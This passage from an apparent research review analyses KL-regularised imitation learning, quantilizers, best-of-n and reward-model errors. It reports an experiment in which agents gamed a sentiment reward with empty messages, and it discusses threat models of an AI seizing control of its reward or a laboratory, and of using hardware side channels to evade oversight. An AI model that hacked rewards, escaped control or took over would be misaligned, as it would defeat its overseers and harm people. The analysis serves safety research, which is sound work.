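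Suppose the base policy copies the representative perfectly, including the one reply in a thousand in which she attaches another client's confidential prices. Clients who see those prices tend to place an order, so the reward is 1 for a leak and 0 for any other reply. The best policy leaks in 0.7 per cent of replies when β is 0.5, 13 per cent when β is 0.2, and 96 per cent when β is 0.1.

Instead of penalising the KL, a designer can cap it at a fixed budget. If the base policy is a perfect copy, the budget limits the reverse KL between the new policy and the demonstrator, so the earlier limit on rare events applies directly. For an event that has a one-in-a-billion chance under the demonstrator, the new policy's probability is at most about 0.06 with a budget of 1 nat, 0.5 with 10 nats and 0.97 with 20 nats. The guarantee is therefore weak at the larger budgets, although any finite budget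 still rules out things the demonstrator never does.

### Why an approximate copy is not enough

A real base policy is only an approximation, and training with log loss makes KL(demonstrator‖base) small, which is the opposite direction from the penalty. Cohen and colleagues prove with a two-outcome example that the two guarantees do not combine. The demonstrator never leaks. The base policy and the new policy both leak with probability ε/2, where ε is at most 1. Then

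- KL(demonstrator‖base) = −ln(1 − ε/2), which is at most ε
- KL(new‖base) = 0
- KL(new‖demonstrator) = infinity

When ε is 0.01, the base policy leaks in 0.5% of cases. It is an excellent imitator by the usual standards, and the new policy satisfies any KL limit by behaving exactly as the base policy does.

Optimising a reward on top of an imitator makes the imitator's errors a bigger problem. An imitator acting alone makes errors at its own error rate, but a reward-maximiser looks for the errors that earn the most reward. If the imitator gives an outcome probability b, making that outcome certain requires a KL divergence of ln(1/b) nats from the imitator, however cautious the demonstrator is. An error with a probability of half a per cent can therefore become certain at a divergence of 5.3 nats.

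### A switch that waits for something new

The two-outcome example does not show how large such errors are in a good imitator. The main theorem of Cohen and colleagues concerns a base policy that is in one sense the best possible. This policy uses *Solomonoff induction*, a Bayesian average over all programs that predict actions, with a prior that halves for each extra bit of program length. No computer can run it exactly. The base policy has learned from a long record of trusted people's actions. An agent then tries to maximise some utility function while staying within a KL budget of the base policy.

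An event is *unprecedented* if it has not occurred before in the agent's history. For the sales program, it could be the first email from a client in Iceland. The proof runs as follows:

1. Take any program that predicts the representative. Write a second program that makes the same predictions until the Icelandic email arrives, and from then on predicts the actions of a policy with nearly the highest achievable utility.
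2. The second program is longer, because it has to describe the event, the utility function, a target for how much utility to reach, and a search for a policy that reaches it. Call the extra length Δ bits. Its prior weight is then at least 2^(−Δ) times that of the original.
3. Until the email arrives, both programs have made identical predictions. No amount of data from the representative can have changed the ratio of their weights.
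4. The same construction works for every program in the average. When the email arrives, programs that predict the near-optimal policy therefore hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight.
5. The average thus gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that the near-optimal policy gives it. The KL from that policy to the average is at most Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

(The published theorem has a slightly larger constant than this proof needs.)

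If Δ is 60 bits, the whole switch uses at most 42 nats of the agent's budget. Over a correspondence of 20,000 tokens, this averages about 0.002 nats per token. The amount doesn't depend on how long the new behaviour lasts or how carefully the representative behaved. The agent can also save its budget by copying the base policy until a suitable event occurs.

The theorem shows that a near-optimal policy exists within the budget, so an agent that optimises perfectly within that budget must also be near-optimal. Whether this is dangerous depends on the utility function. Cohen and colleagues consider a reward that imperfectly reflects what people want, and an agent that can secure the maximum by seizing control of how it is rewarded. A budget that allows near-maximal reward would then allow the takeover, even if nobody in the training data would attempt one.

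More data helps only by leaving fewer simple events that have not yet happened. After a million clients from every country, for example, the agent can no longer wait for the first Icelandic email and has to wait for something that takes longer to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still to come grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity. Their proof uses events such as "the history reaches step T", since some gigantic numbers have very short descriptions. Such a step could lie far beyond the working life of any real agent, so this result alone is weak evidence about a deployment of a few years. More persuasive evidence, which Cohen and colleagues also note, is that developers of self-driving cars keep meeting unprecedented road conditions despite enormous datasets.

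### A teacher that learned to say nothing

Cohen and colleagues tested whether anything similar happens with a neural network, using the open language model Mixtral-8x7B both as the base policy and as part of the environment. The agent wrote a teacher's lines in a conversation, and Mixtral wrote the student's. After each student reply, a small sentiment classifier gave the agent a reward between 0 and 1 for how positive the reply sounded. Each episode lasted 256 tokens.

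The usual constant penalty per token worked badly. Once the agent found a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, but a penalty strong enough to prevent this stopped the agent from learning anything. The researchers instead built a policy that could not exceed a total KL budget for the episode, and raised the budget gradually during training. They trained three agents with a final budget of 20 nats and four with 10 nats, and discarded one of the four because it did not learn to earn much reward.

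The agents learned to send empty messages. The student then tended to reply with empty messages, which the classifier scored as neutral, worth 0.5 each. These exchanges were so short that many fitted into one episode. With 20 nats, the agent used many of them on the first few silences, after which Mixtral itself gave further silence a high probability, so continuing it used almost none. The agent also switched from double to single line spacing to fit in more exchanges. With 10 nats, the agent had too few to change the spacing and only partly succeeded in keeping the conversation empty, though it used nearly all of them trying.

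Another language model, GPT-3.5-turbo, compared pairs of transcripts. The table gives the share of comparisons that the more heavily optimised policy won.

| Comparison | "Better" | "More complex/unpredictable" |
|---|---|---|
| 20 nats against base model | 11.3 per cent | 4.0 per cent |
| 10 nats against base model | 15.3 per cent | 29.0 per cent |
| 20 nats against 10 nats | 17.7 per cent | 14.3 per cent |

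When Cohen and colleagues doubled the episode length and kept the total KL budget the same, the average KL per token halved. Empty replies were about as frequent as before with a budget of 10 nats and more frequent with 20. Behaviour can therefore change completely even when the KL per token is low, and they advise developers to monitor the total KL.

They also argue that the agent was further from real people than from Mixtral. A budget of 10 nats lets the agent always do something that the base policy does in only about one in 22,000 conversations. They find it implausible that in as many as one in 22,000 real conversations, a teacher keeps answering remarks like "I didn't want to bother you" with silence. This seems a reasonable judgement about the training data, though it is not a measurement.

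The experiment does not confirm the whole theory. In the theorem, the dangerous policy is simple because it maximises reward, and a short program can specify it as "whatever scores highest", whereas silence is simple for unrelated reasons. Cohen and colleagues say that they have not verified this link between maximising reward and simplicity, and that both the base model and the training were too weak to show the full failure. They did observe that a reward-maximiser can push an imitator into simple behaviour that people would hardly ever show, and that continuing this behaviour adds little further divergence from the imitator.

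### A worse distance and a better base policy

Replacing KL with total variation would not help. Cohen and colleagues prove that if an agent maximises utility within a total variation limit, only optimal actions become more likely than under the base policy. Total variation measures only how much probability is moved, so the agent moves as much as the limit allows to whatever scores highest. This holds even if the base policy is a perfect copy of the demonstrator. If maximal reward requires a catastrophe, a limit of 0.01 allows the agent to attempt one in 1 per cent of trajectories.

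Their positive result keeps the KL limit and changes the base policy to the cautious imitator, whose own probability for an action never exceeds the demonstrator's while the true policy is in the top set. Dividing by a smaller number gives a larger ratio, so for every policy

KL(new‖cautious imitator) ≥ KL(new‖demonstrator)

Any policy within the KL budget of the cautious imitator is then within the same budget of the demonstrator. In the earlier example, the representative sends the price list 80 per cent of the time, and the cautious imitator assigns that action a probability of 70 per cent. A policy that always sends it has a KL of ln(1/0.7), or 0.36, from the imitator, but only ln(1/0.8), or 0.22, from the representative.

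This repairs the missing triangle inequality, but the new policy inherits whatever weakness the budget already had with a perfect copy.

Sometimes no policy fits the budget, because the models disagree so much that the minimums are close to zero for every action. The agent must then be free to decline to act and, preferably, to ask the demonstrator for help. To discourage needless refusals, the designer can give unfinished trajectories a utility of zero. Nobody has tested the combination, because the cautious imitator is still impractical.

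### Choosing among the imitator's own suggestions

A designer can also use the reward to choose among things the imitator would do anyway, instead of searching for the best policy within a KL budget. Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer* picks at random from the best-scoring fraction *f* of the base policy's actions. According to *New paper* (2015), an announcement from Taylor's then employer, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), choosing from the top 10 per cent raises the expected cost to at most 10 times that of the base policy, and choosing from the top 1 per cent to at most 100 times. The cost can be anything the reward omits, as long as it is never negative.

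The proof is that restricting the choice to a fraction f of the distribution multiplies the probability of each remaining action, and therefore the average of any non-negative cost, by at most 1/f. The limit on probabilities is a likelihood-ratio bound relative to the base policy. Taylor also proved that no other policy with the same bound achieves a higher expected utility.

*Best-of-n sampling* is a close relative that developers of language models commonly use. The system draws n outputs from the base policy and returns the one with the highest reward. If F is the probability that a random output scores no higher than y, and G the probability that it scores strictly lower, Beirami and colleagues show that the chance of returning y is

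Fⁿ − Gⁿ

when no two outputs have the same reward. Since F − G is the base policy's probability for y, and neither F nor G exceeds 1, the result is at most n times that probability. Many papers state that the KL from the base policy is ln n − (n − 1)/n. Beirami and colleagues prove that this is only an upper bound. If the base policy tosses a fair coin and the reward favours heads, the KL never exceeds ln 2, however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit.

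The table uses the earlier base policy, which leaks prices in one reply out of a thousand, and a reward that scores leaks above everything else. The last column shows the highest leak rate that a KL limit of the same size would allow on its own.

| n, or 1/f | Quantilizer leaks | Best-of-n leaks | KL of best-of-n, at most | Leaks allowed by that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 1.40 | 0.29 |
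| 100 | 0.10 | 0.095 | 3.62 | 0.62 |
| 1,000 | 1.00 | 0.63 | 5.91 | 0.90 |

If the base policy leaked only once in a billion replies, best-of-1,000 would leak at most once in a million, whereas a KL limit of 5.91 would allow a leak rate of about 0.3. Two policies at the same KL from the base can therefore carry very different risks, and the KL figures that researchers usually report for best-of-n understate how safe it is. A modest n also gives much of the benefit. Beirami and colleagues show that best-of-n beats a single draw from the base policy at most n/(n + 1) of the time, and this limit is already 91 per cent for n = 10.

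Likelihood-ratio bounds can also be chained, unlike KL bounds. If the base policy is at most c times as likely as the demonstrator to cause an event, and the new policy is at most n times as likely as the base, then the new policy is at most cn times as likely as the demonstrator. However, log-loss training does not guarantee such a c. If the representative never leaks but the base policy leaks in half a per cent of replies, no finite c exists, and best-of-10 can raise the leak rate to as much as 5 per cent.

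Both methods lose their guarantee when a system applies them repeatedly. Suppose the representative gives a further discount in half of her replies, and discounts score well because clients like them. A quantilizer that chooses each reply from the better half of hers will always give a discount. Twenty discounts in a row are then certain, though she would give them only one time in a million. Choosing from the better half of her whole correspondences would at most double that probability. But a system can hardly sample and compare whole correspondences with a real client, because the client answers only the reply that is actually sent.

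A subtler failure comes from what the reward leaves out. *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) splits true performance into the explicit reward and an implicit part that only the demonstrations convey. If the implicit part can only lower performance, and does so by k on average in the demonstrations, a quantilizer's performance is at least its average explicit reward minus k/f. If the implicit part can also raise performance by a large amount, this guarantee disappears, and Carey proves that plain imitation then has the best guarantee. For example, suppose half of the representative's replies earn a client's lasting trust, worth 100, and the other half destroy it, worth −100. The implicit part averages zero, so the demonstrations look acceptable, but the half with the higher sales scores may be the half that destroys trust.

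Carey also tested quantilizers on two simulated control tasks and a pinball game, each with a deliberately flawed reward. In one task, the reward for a hopping robot was how far it leaned forward, and an ordinary reinforcement learner leaned until it fell over. Quantilizers achieved better true performance than reinforcement learning in all three tasks. They rarely beat plain imitation, except with the hopping robot, where copying the best 1 per cent of 3,835 demonstrations worked much better than copying them all. These quantilizers were networks trained on the selected demonstrations, so they only approximated the distribution that the theorem covers. In the pinball game, the only task where the theory offered a guarantee, they did somewhat worse than imitation.

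### Rewards with occasional enormous errors

In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the reward is a model trained on people's judgements of a language model's answers. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) treats this reward as true utility plus an error, and shows that whether a KL penalty protects against the error depends on how often very large errors occur under the base policy. A distribution is *heavy-tailed* if the probability of exceeding t falls more slowly than any exponential in t.

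With a heavy-tailed reward, a policy can have an arbitrarily high average reward while its KL from the base policy is arbitrarily small. Suppose the base policy's reward exceeds t with probability 1/t³. A new policy gives an answer with a reward above a million once in 100,000 answers and otherwise copies the base. Its average reward rises by at least 10, and its KL is about 0.0003 nats. If the probability of exceeding t were e^(−t), the same change would produce a KL of about 10 nats.

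When the enormous rewards come from errors and true utility is light-tailed, a policy this close to the base gains almost no utility. It behaves normally nearly all the time and very occasionally produces something that the reward model greatly overrates. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure ceases to be a good measure once it becomes a target. Selecting outputs above a rising threshold leads to the same result under slightly stronger conditions. Heavy-tailed errors therefore also remove the benefit of best-of-n and quantilizers at extreme settings, although their limits on risk still hold.

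If the reward model's errors are light-tailed and independent of true utility, and utility has no upper limit, weakening the penalty raises utility without limit. This can fail if the errors depend on utility. For example, when errors are larger for mediocre answers than for good ones, most of the highest-scoring answers can be mediocre ones that the reward model overrates.

Kwa and colleagues looked for heavy tails in two open reward models, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. Rewards for text written by a language model looked light-tailed, though one test on random tokens was ambiguous. They also searched for inputs with unusually high rewards. Using the best one in 1 per cent of answers would have added 13 nats of KL divergence and raised the average reward by only about 0.02. These results offer some reassurance about those models, but they also mean that heavy tails probably do not explain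 why optimising against such models has made answers worse in other researchers' experiments. Kwa and colleagues suspect that errors and utility are not independent in practice.

A developer could avoid the problem by capping the reward, at least where very large rewards carry no real information. But a cap would not prevent the switch to new behaviour after an unprecedented event, because the utility function in that theorem already lies between 0 and 1.

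### Penalising large ratios more heavily

*Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization* (Huang, Zhan and colleagues, 2024) proposes adding a chi-squared term to the KL penalty, because chi-squared divergence grows much faster than KL when probability ratios are large. If rewards lie between 0 and R, the best policy under KL alone can multiply an output's probability by up to about e^(R/β). With the extra term, the largest factor is about 1 + R/β. For R = 1 and β = 0.1, the largest factor falls from about 22,000 to about 11.

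Their main reason is statistical. A reward model learns from samples of the base policy's answers, so it is accurate on those and perhaps nowhere else. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality,

average error under the new policy ≤ √((1 + chi-squared) × average squared error under the base policy)

If the average squared error is 0.0001, a policy with a chi-squared divergence of 99 has an average error of at most 0.1. KL gives no comparable bound. Huang and colleagues use this result to change one line of Direct Preference Optimization, a popular way to train on people's choices between pairs of answers without a separate reward model. The original method uses the logarithm of the ratio between new and base probabilities, and they add the ratio itself. They prove that the trained policy does nearly as well as any policy that the data cover adequately. The theorem concerns average reward, but the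 exact optimum also has a bounded likelihood ratio to the base policy, which makes the method more useful against rare events than a KL penalty of the same strength.

Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, apply the chi-squared divergence to occupancy measures, which record the situations a policy reaches as well as its actions. They assume that the reward in use, the *proxy*, has a correlation r with the true reward on the base policy's behaviour. In a traffic simulation, for instance, average speed is a good proxy for short journeys as long as everyone drives roughly as people do. Reward hacking means that optimising the proxy leaves the true reward lower than it was under the base policy. Laidlaw and colleagues prove that the proxy reward minus a suitable chi-squared penalty gives a lower bound on the improvement in true reward. *Robust Optimization for Mitigating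 Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies* (2026), which builds on their framework, gives the strength of the penalty as

σ · √(1 − r²)

where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward under the base policy. A correlation of 0.9 requires a strength of 0.44σ, and a correlation of 0.99 still requires 0.14σ.

Laidlaw and colleagues compared penalties on occupancy measures with penalties on action probabilities in traffic control, pandemic policy, blood glucose regulation and RLHF. Occupancy penalties led to a higher true reward in every environment, and chi-squared divergence was less sensitive than KL to the choice of penalty strength. They estimated the divergence with a discriminator, as GAIL does, so the method does not penalise differences that the discriminator misses.

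A very rare disaster would also be hard to include in r. Suppose an event has a probability of one in a billion and does a million times as much damage as an ordinary fluctuation in reward. It accounts for nearly all the variance of the true reward, and a proxy that ignores it has a correlation of about 0.03. An estimate from a million recorded steps would almost certainly include no such event, so it might give a correlation of 0.9 and lead to a penalty that is far too low.

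### What developers are likely to accept

All these limits reduce performance. People want AI systems partly for results that no demonstrator could achieve, such as a cure for malaria, and the steps towards them may be very unlike anything a person would do. Limiting how far a system can depart from human behaviour restricts useful novelty as well as harmful novelty. Cohen and colleagues concede that they have "no roadmap to A+ performance" and aim for systems that are moderately superhuman and not catastrophic.

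Google DeepMind's *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) is more pessimistic about making agents optimise less hard in general. It argues that this weakens an agent's planning everywhere, including where planning is harmless, and that the added safety is unlikely to justify the loss. It describes a narrower alternative in which training never rewards an action for consequences beyond a short horizon, and instead uses approval from a person or model to account for longer-term effects. In experiments with language-model agents, Farquhar and colleagues found that this method prevented reward hacking that takes several steps to set up. The method would not prevent harmful actions that are rewarded immediately.

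The KL penalty has survived partly because it takes little compute and makes training more stable. Cohen and colleagues stated in 2024 that all leading models have one. *EMA Policy Gradient* still presented the penalised objective as the usual one in 2026, but a convention in research papers does not show what the leading companies do with their newest models. Without the penalty, a developer would lose even the guarantee that the new policy avoids everything the base policy never does.

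## What a perfect match to the demonstrator would still leave open

Suppose that in the setting the software company studied, its imitator gives every correspondence exactly the same probability as the sales representative does, and nobody trains it further on a reward. Premises 2 and 3 of the safety argument then hold as well as they can, since the distance is zero and every event is as likely under the imitator as under her. The argument can still fail if she is not safe enough for the way the company uses her imitator (premise 1), or if that use differs from the setting studied (premise 4).

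### The demonstrator's own rare acts

A perfect copy of a person might do the worst things that person might do. Cohen and colleagues care most about very rare events, because a rise in probability from one in a billion to 1 per cent is much more alarming than a rise from 1 to 2 per cent. But running many copies can greatly increase the chance that a rare event happens, even if every copy matches its demonstrator exactly.

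Say the representative has a one in 100,000 chance each year of publishing the company's whole client database, perhaps in a rage after a bad week. (The figure is only an illustration.) Over a forty-year career that comes to 0.04 per cent, which most employers would accept. Now the company runs 10,000 copies for ten years, each doing as much work in a year as she does. If the copies fail independently, the chance that at least one of them publishes the database is

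1 − (1 − 10⁻⁵)^100,000 ≈ 0.63

If each copy also worked ten times as fast as she does, it would be almost certain. To keep the chance below 1 per cent at her speed, the yearly rate would have to be below one in ten million.

Even if each copy of an imitator matches the demonstrator exactly, the copies may not fail independently. Two coins glued together can each be fair and still always land the same way up. Copies of an imitator have the same weights and may all read the same news story or company announcement. If they also choose their replies in the same way, they may all fail at once.

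| How the copies fail | Chance of any failure in ten years | Copies failing at once | Expected number of failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independently | 63 per cent | usually 1 | 1 |
| In 100 groups of 100 | 1 per cent | 100 | 1 |
| All together | 0.01 per cent | 10,000 | 1 |

Independent copies are the most dangerous if one leak is enough to ruin the company, but shared failures are far worse when the harm requires many failures at once. Suppose the copies ran a service that could survive losing a few of them. The chance that half of the 10,000 fail in the same year is below 10⁻²⁰⁰⁰⁰ if they are independent, but one in 100,000 if they fail together. Shared failures also weaken supervision. In an office, a calmer colleague might stop the representative, but a copy of her that has read the same infuriating message may not.

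Measuring the yearly rate would help with premise 1, but by the rule of three, showing that it is below one in ten million takes 30 million working years without a failure. A profession with a million members accumulates that much experience in thirty years, so disciplinary records might provide an estimate, if such acts usually come to light and the representative is typical of her profession. To measure how far copies share failures, the company could send the same strange message to many of them and count how many fail. It could also give fewer copies access to the database. With 100 copies instead of 10,000, the ten-year risk falls to about 1 per cent even if they fail independently.

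### Situations no demonstrator has been in

A distance of zero guarantees that the imitator behaves like the demonstrator only in histories that can occur in the setting studied. It can do anything in other histories without increasing the distance. A small but nonzero distance also allows the imitator to behave very differently in rare histories. For example, if one correspondence in 10,000 involves a legal threat, an imitator that departs from the representative in one in 10,000 could mishandle every legal threat.

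The company can control this if it knows how use differs from the recordings. If no kind of history is more than K times as common in use as in the recordings, the imitator's average error in use is at most K times its average error on the recordings. But some situations in use never appear in the recordings, which makes K infinite.

A perfect match to the demonstrator doesn't settle what happens when many copies of her work at once. Suppose the representative grants an unauthorised discount to one in 1,000 clients who tell her a certain hard-luck story. Someone sends the story to 1,000 copies under different names. Each copy sees one ordinary email and responds exactly as she would, so there is a 63 per cent chance that at least one grants the discount. The representative herself would have become suspicious after a few identical emails. The company could let the copies see one another's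 mail, but no recording of her covers a situation in which 900 other versions of her have already answered the same story.

Speed creates similar gaps. A copy that runs a thousand times faster than a person does almost three years of work in the day it waits for its manager's answer. It may also find evidence that it is a program. A faithful imitator would then do what the representative would do if she discovered she was a program, which nobody has observed. Some researchers worry that such an imitator would panic. Others expect well-adjusted people to cope, and would have the real person take over whenever the situation is unfamiliar. But the real person knows she is not a program, so her choices are weak evidence about what she would do if she were one.

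Unusual access is the most worrying case. A researcher who could seize control of her AI laboratory by force but never does provides real evidence of restraint, because she had the opportunity. The history that Cohen and Hutter cite is weaker evidence. As critics point out, nobody has ever been able to take total control over humanity, so the record doesn't show what people would do if they could. One critic would be surprised if fewer than 10 per cent of people wanted to take ten trillion dollars without broad consent, given the ability to do so and keep the money. Defenders reply that people usually gain power gradually and have less desire for more as they gain it, and that many imitators would hold one another in check. That last point depends on the imitators not failing together. Cohen and Hutter's other claim, that very few people would accept human extinction even if they had total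 control, seems much safer.

Even the researcher's record is ambiguous. She may have held back because she has no wish to run the laboratory, or because she expected to fail and go to prison. An exact imitator reproduces her restraint either way. But if the company puts it in charge of the laboratory's locks and servers, where a takeover would probably succeed, the two explanations predict different behaviour. Finding out which is right would require recording people who believe that they have such access and that nobody is watching. An employer could set up such a test with a small sum of money at stake, but hardly with control over a country.

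Without such recordings, what the learner does depends on how it generalises. Cohen and Hutter discuss an argument by the AI researcher David Krueger that achieving a goal optimally is often a simpler idea than achieving it as a human would. A learner might therefore learn to pursue goals optimally and, in a new situation, seize control of humanity to make sure it succeeds. They reply that a learner has to explain all of its data, and nobody in the data has ever been that thorough. For example, even an author who spends hours on the wording of a paper does not first take over the world to make sure of getting it right. A model in which people act like people in most contexts but optimally in a few would be needlessly complicated. This seems a good answer to Krueger's argument, but it leaves open which of several possible motives the learner will attribute to the researcher when predicting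 how the researcher would use the new access.

Cohen and Hutter also consider an imitator that treats its own history as the opening of a story about a superintelligent AI. They think this would happen only if somebody set it up deliberately. The imitator would then continue the story as a human author would, and human authors do not know how to take over the world. This is reassuring about a takeover, as long as the imitator's abilities stay close to the author's, but less so about smaller harms. If the imitator can run commands, it could delete the client database while playing a character, which takes no more skill than an ordinary author has.

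### Environments that tell people from machines

When the clients react in the same way to both policies, the clients' probabilities cancel. If clients can tell who is writing and the imitator is perfect, the policies' probabilities cancel instead. The imitator's probability for a trajectory, divided by the representative's, is then

product over all steps of E(oₜ | history, machine) / E(oₜ | history, human)

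Better learning cannot change this ratio, because it depends only on the clients' reactions. Suppose every client who learns that a program writes the emails cancels the contract, whatever the emails contain, while the representative's clients all stay. The program and the representative have identical policies, but the total variation distance between their trajectory distributions is 1, and no other policy for the program would reduce it. A theorem that events unfold alike in every environment would therefore be false. Cohen and colleagues need their fairness condition for this reason, and they remark that without it, it is unclear what imitation accomplishes.

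A weaker assumption would still give a useful bound. Suppose that at each step, the distributions of clients' reactions to the imitator and to the representative differ by at most η in total variation. Then over H steps, the distribution of a perfect imitator's trajectories differs from the representative's by at most Hη. For η = 0.002 and H = 50 replies, the bound is 0.1.

The company could estimate some of these differences by experiment. It would send all clients the same replies but tell a random half that a program wrote them. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a rise in the rate of some reaction from 10 to 11 per cent, it would need about 15,000 clients in each group. An experiment of this size would probably miss rare reactions, such as an elaborate attempt to extract another client's prices. The result would also go out of date as clients learned how the program behaves.

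Even if people treated the AI exactly as they treat the demonstrator, its actions could have different physical effects. In the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, Kosoy noted that a person taking an action and an AI taking the same action are "not physically identical events", and that an attack might exploit this. A computer gives off heat and radio signals while computing, and these are not part of the output used to measure the distance. A hostile model might in principle use them to affect the world while its output still matches the demonstrator's perfectly.

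Cohen and Hutter consider this unlikely. Engineers build computers so that ordinary calculations have no such side effects, so a subroutine would have no reason to look for any. Another comment on the post recommends homomorphic encryption, which computes on data without decrypting them. The model would then have no information about which encrypted values the hardware is handling, which is meant to prevent it from using the computation's physical side effects. Without such a safeguard, the safety argument has to assume that the imitator affects the world only through its output.

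### Imitators that call other imitators

An imitator of one person cannot do much better than that person, so some researchers want to combine many imitators. In *iterated distillation and amplification*, a person answers questions with the help of several copies of the current imitator, and the next imitator learns to copy the assisted person. Christiano's *HCH* is an idealised version, a tree in which a simulated person can pass parts of a question to other simulated people, who can do the same.

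If every imitator in the tree were perfect, the whole tree would match one made of real people, but small errors can compound. Suppose each call can make a bad event at most 1 + ε times as likely as it would be with a real person. Over N calls, the factors can multiply to (1 + ε)^N. For a million calls, an ε of one in a million gives a factor of about 2.7, but an ε of 1 per cent gives about 10⁴³²¹, which is too large to be a useful bound.

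This is why Christiano suggested in the comments on *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem* that ε may have to be as low as 1/N. Christiano hoped to avoid needing so small an ε by having each predictor also learn from what the demonstrator would have done elsewhere in the tree, which might give a bound on the tree as a whole. Cohen doubted that a larger ε would be enough, but did not understand the proposal well enough to call it infeasible. If Christiano is also right that the number of questions to the real person must grow at least as fast as 1/ε, a tree of a million calls would require at least a million questions, so the imitator would save her work only if the company used it for many trees.

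Repeated rounds of training lead to the same growth. Suppose the helped person makes ten calls per question, and each new imitator is within one in a billion of the helped person in total variation. Each round can then multiply the inherited error by ten and add up to another one in a billion. The bound on the sixth imitator's error is 111,111 times the first imitator's, or about one in 9,000. When a commenter raised this kind of drift, Cohen replied that the bounds should chain together, "but they would definitely grow".

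Another commenter argued that the problem is not fatal, because chaining only makes the imitation last longer and a designer can compensate by making the learner more cautious, with limited drawbacks. But the commenter conceded that after enough rounds, the person being helped becomes too complex for the imitator to simulate exactly, so realizability fails. There is also a risk that if the imitator predicts what someone would write after years of thought, the predicted world might by then contain a hostile AI that influences the answer. Having many copies work in parallel for a short time avoids this risk, but only suits questions that people can split into parts.

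The company could check a small tree by having real people answer all fifty of its calls and comparing the results with the imitators'. This would reveal common errors but could not establish an ε of one in a million.

Christiano also thought that HCH is probably not aligned, even with perfect simulations of people. A person who sees only a fragment of a task can respond sensibly to that fragment without knowing what the whole task is for. One copy of the representative might list a client's financial worries, another might draft a friendly email about deadlines, and a third might choose when to send it. Together they could pressure the client in a way the representative herself would have refused to. Her own record does not establish premise 1 for the tree, because the demonstrator is now a large organisation of people who each see very little, and nobody has observed how such an organisation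 behaves.
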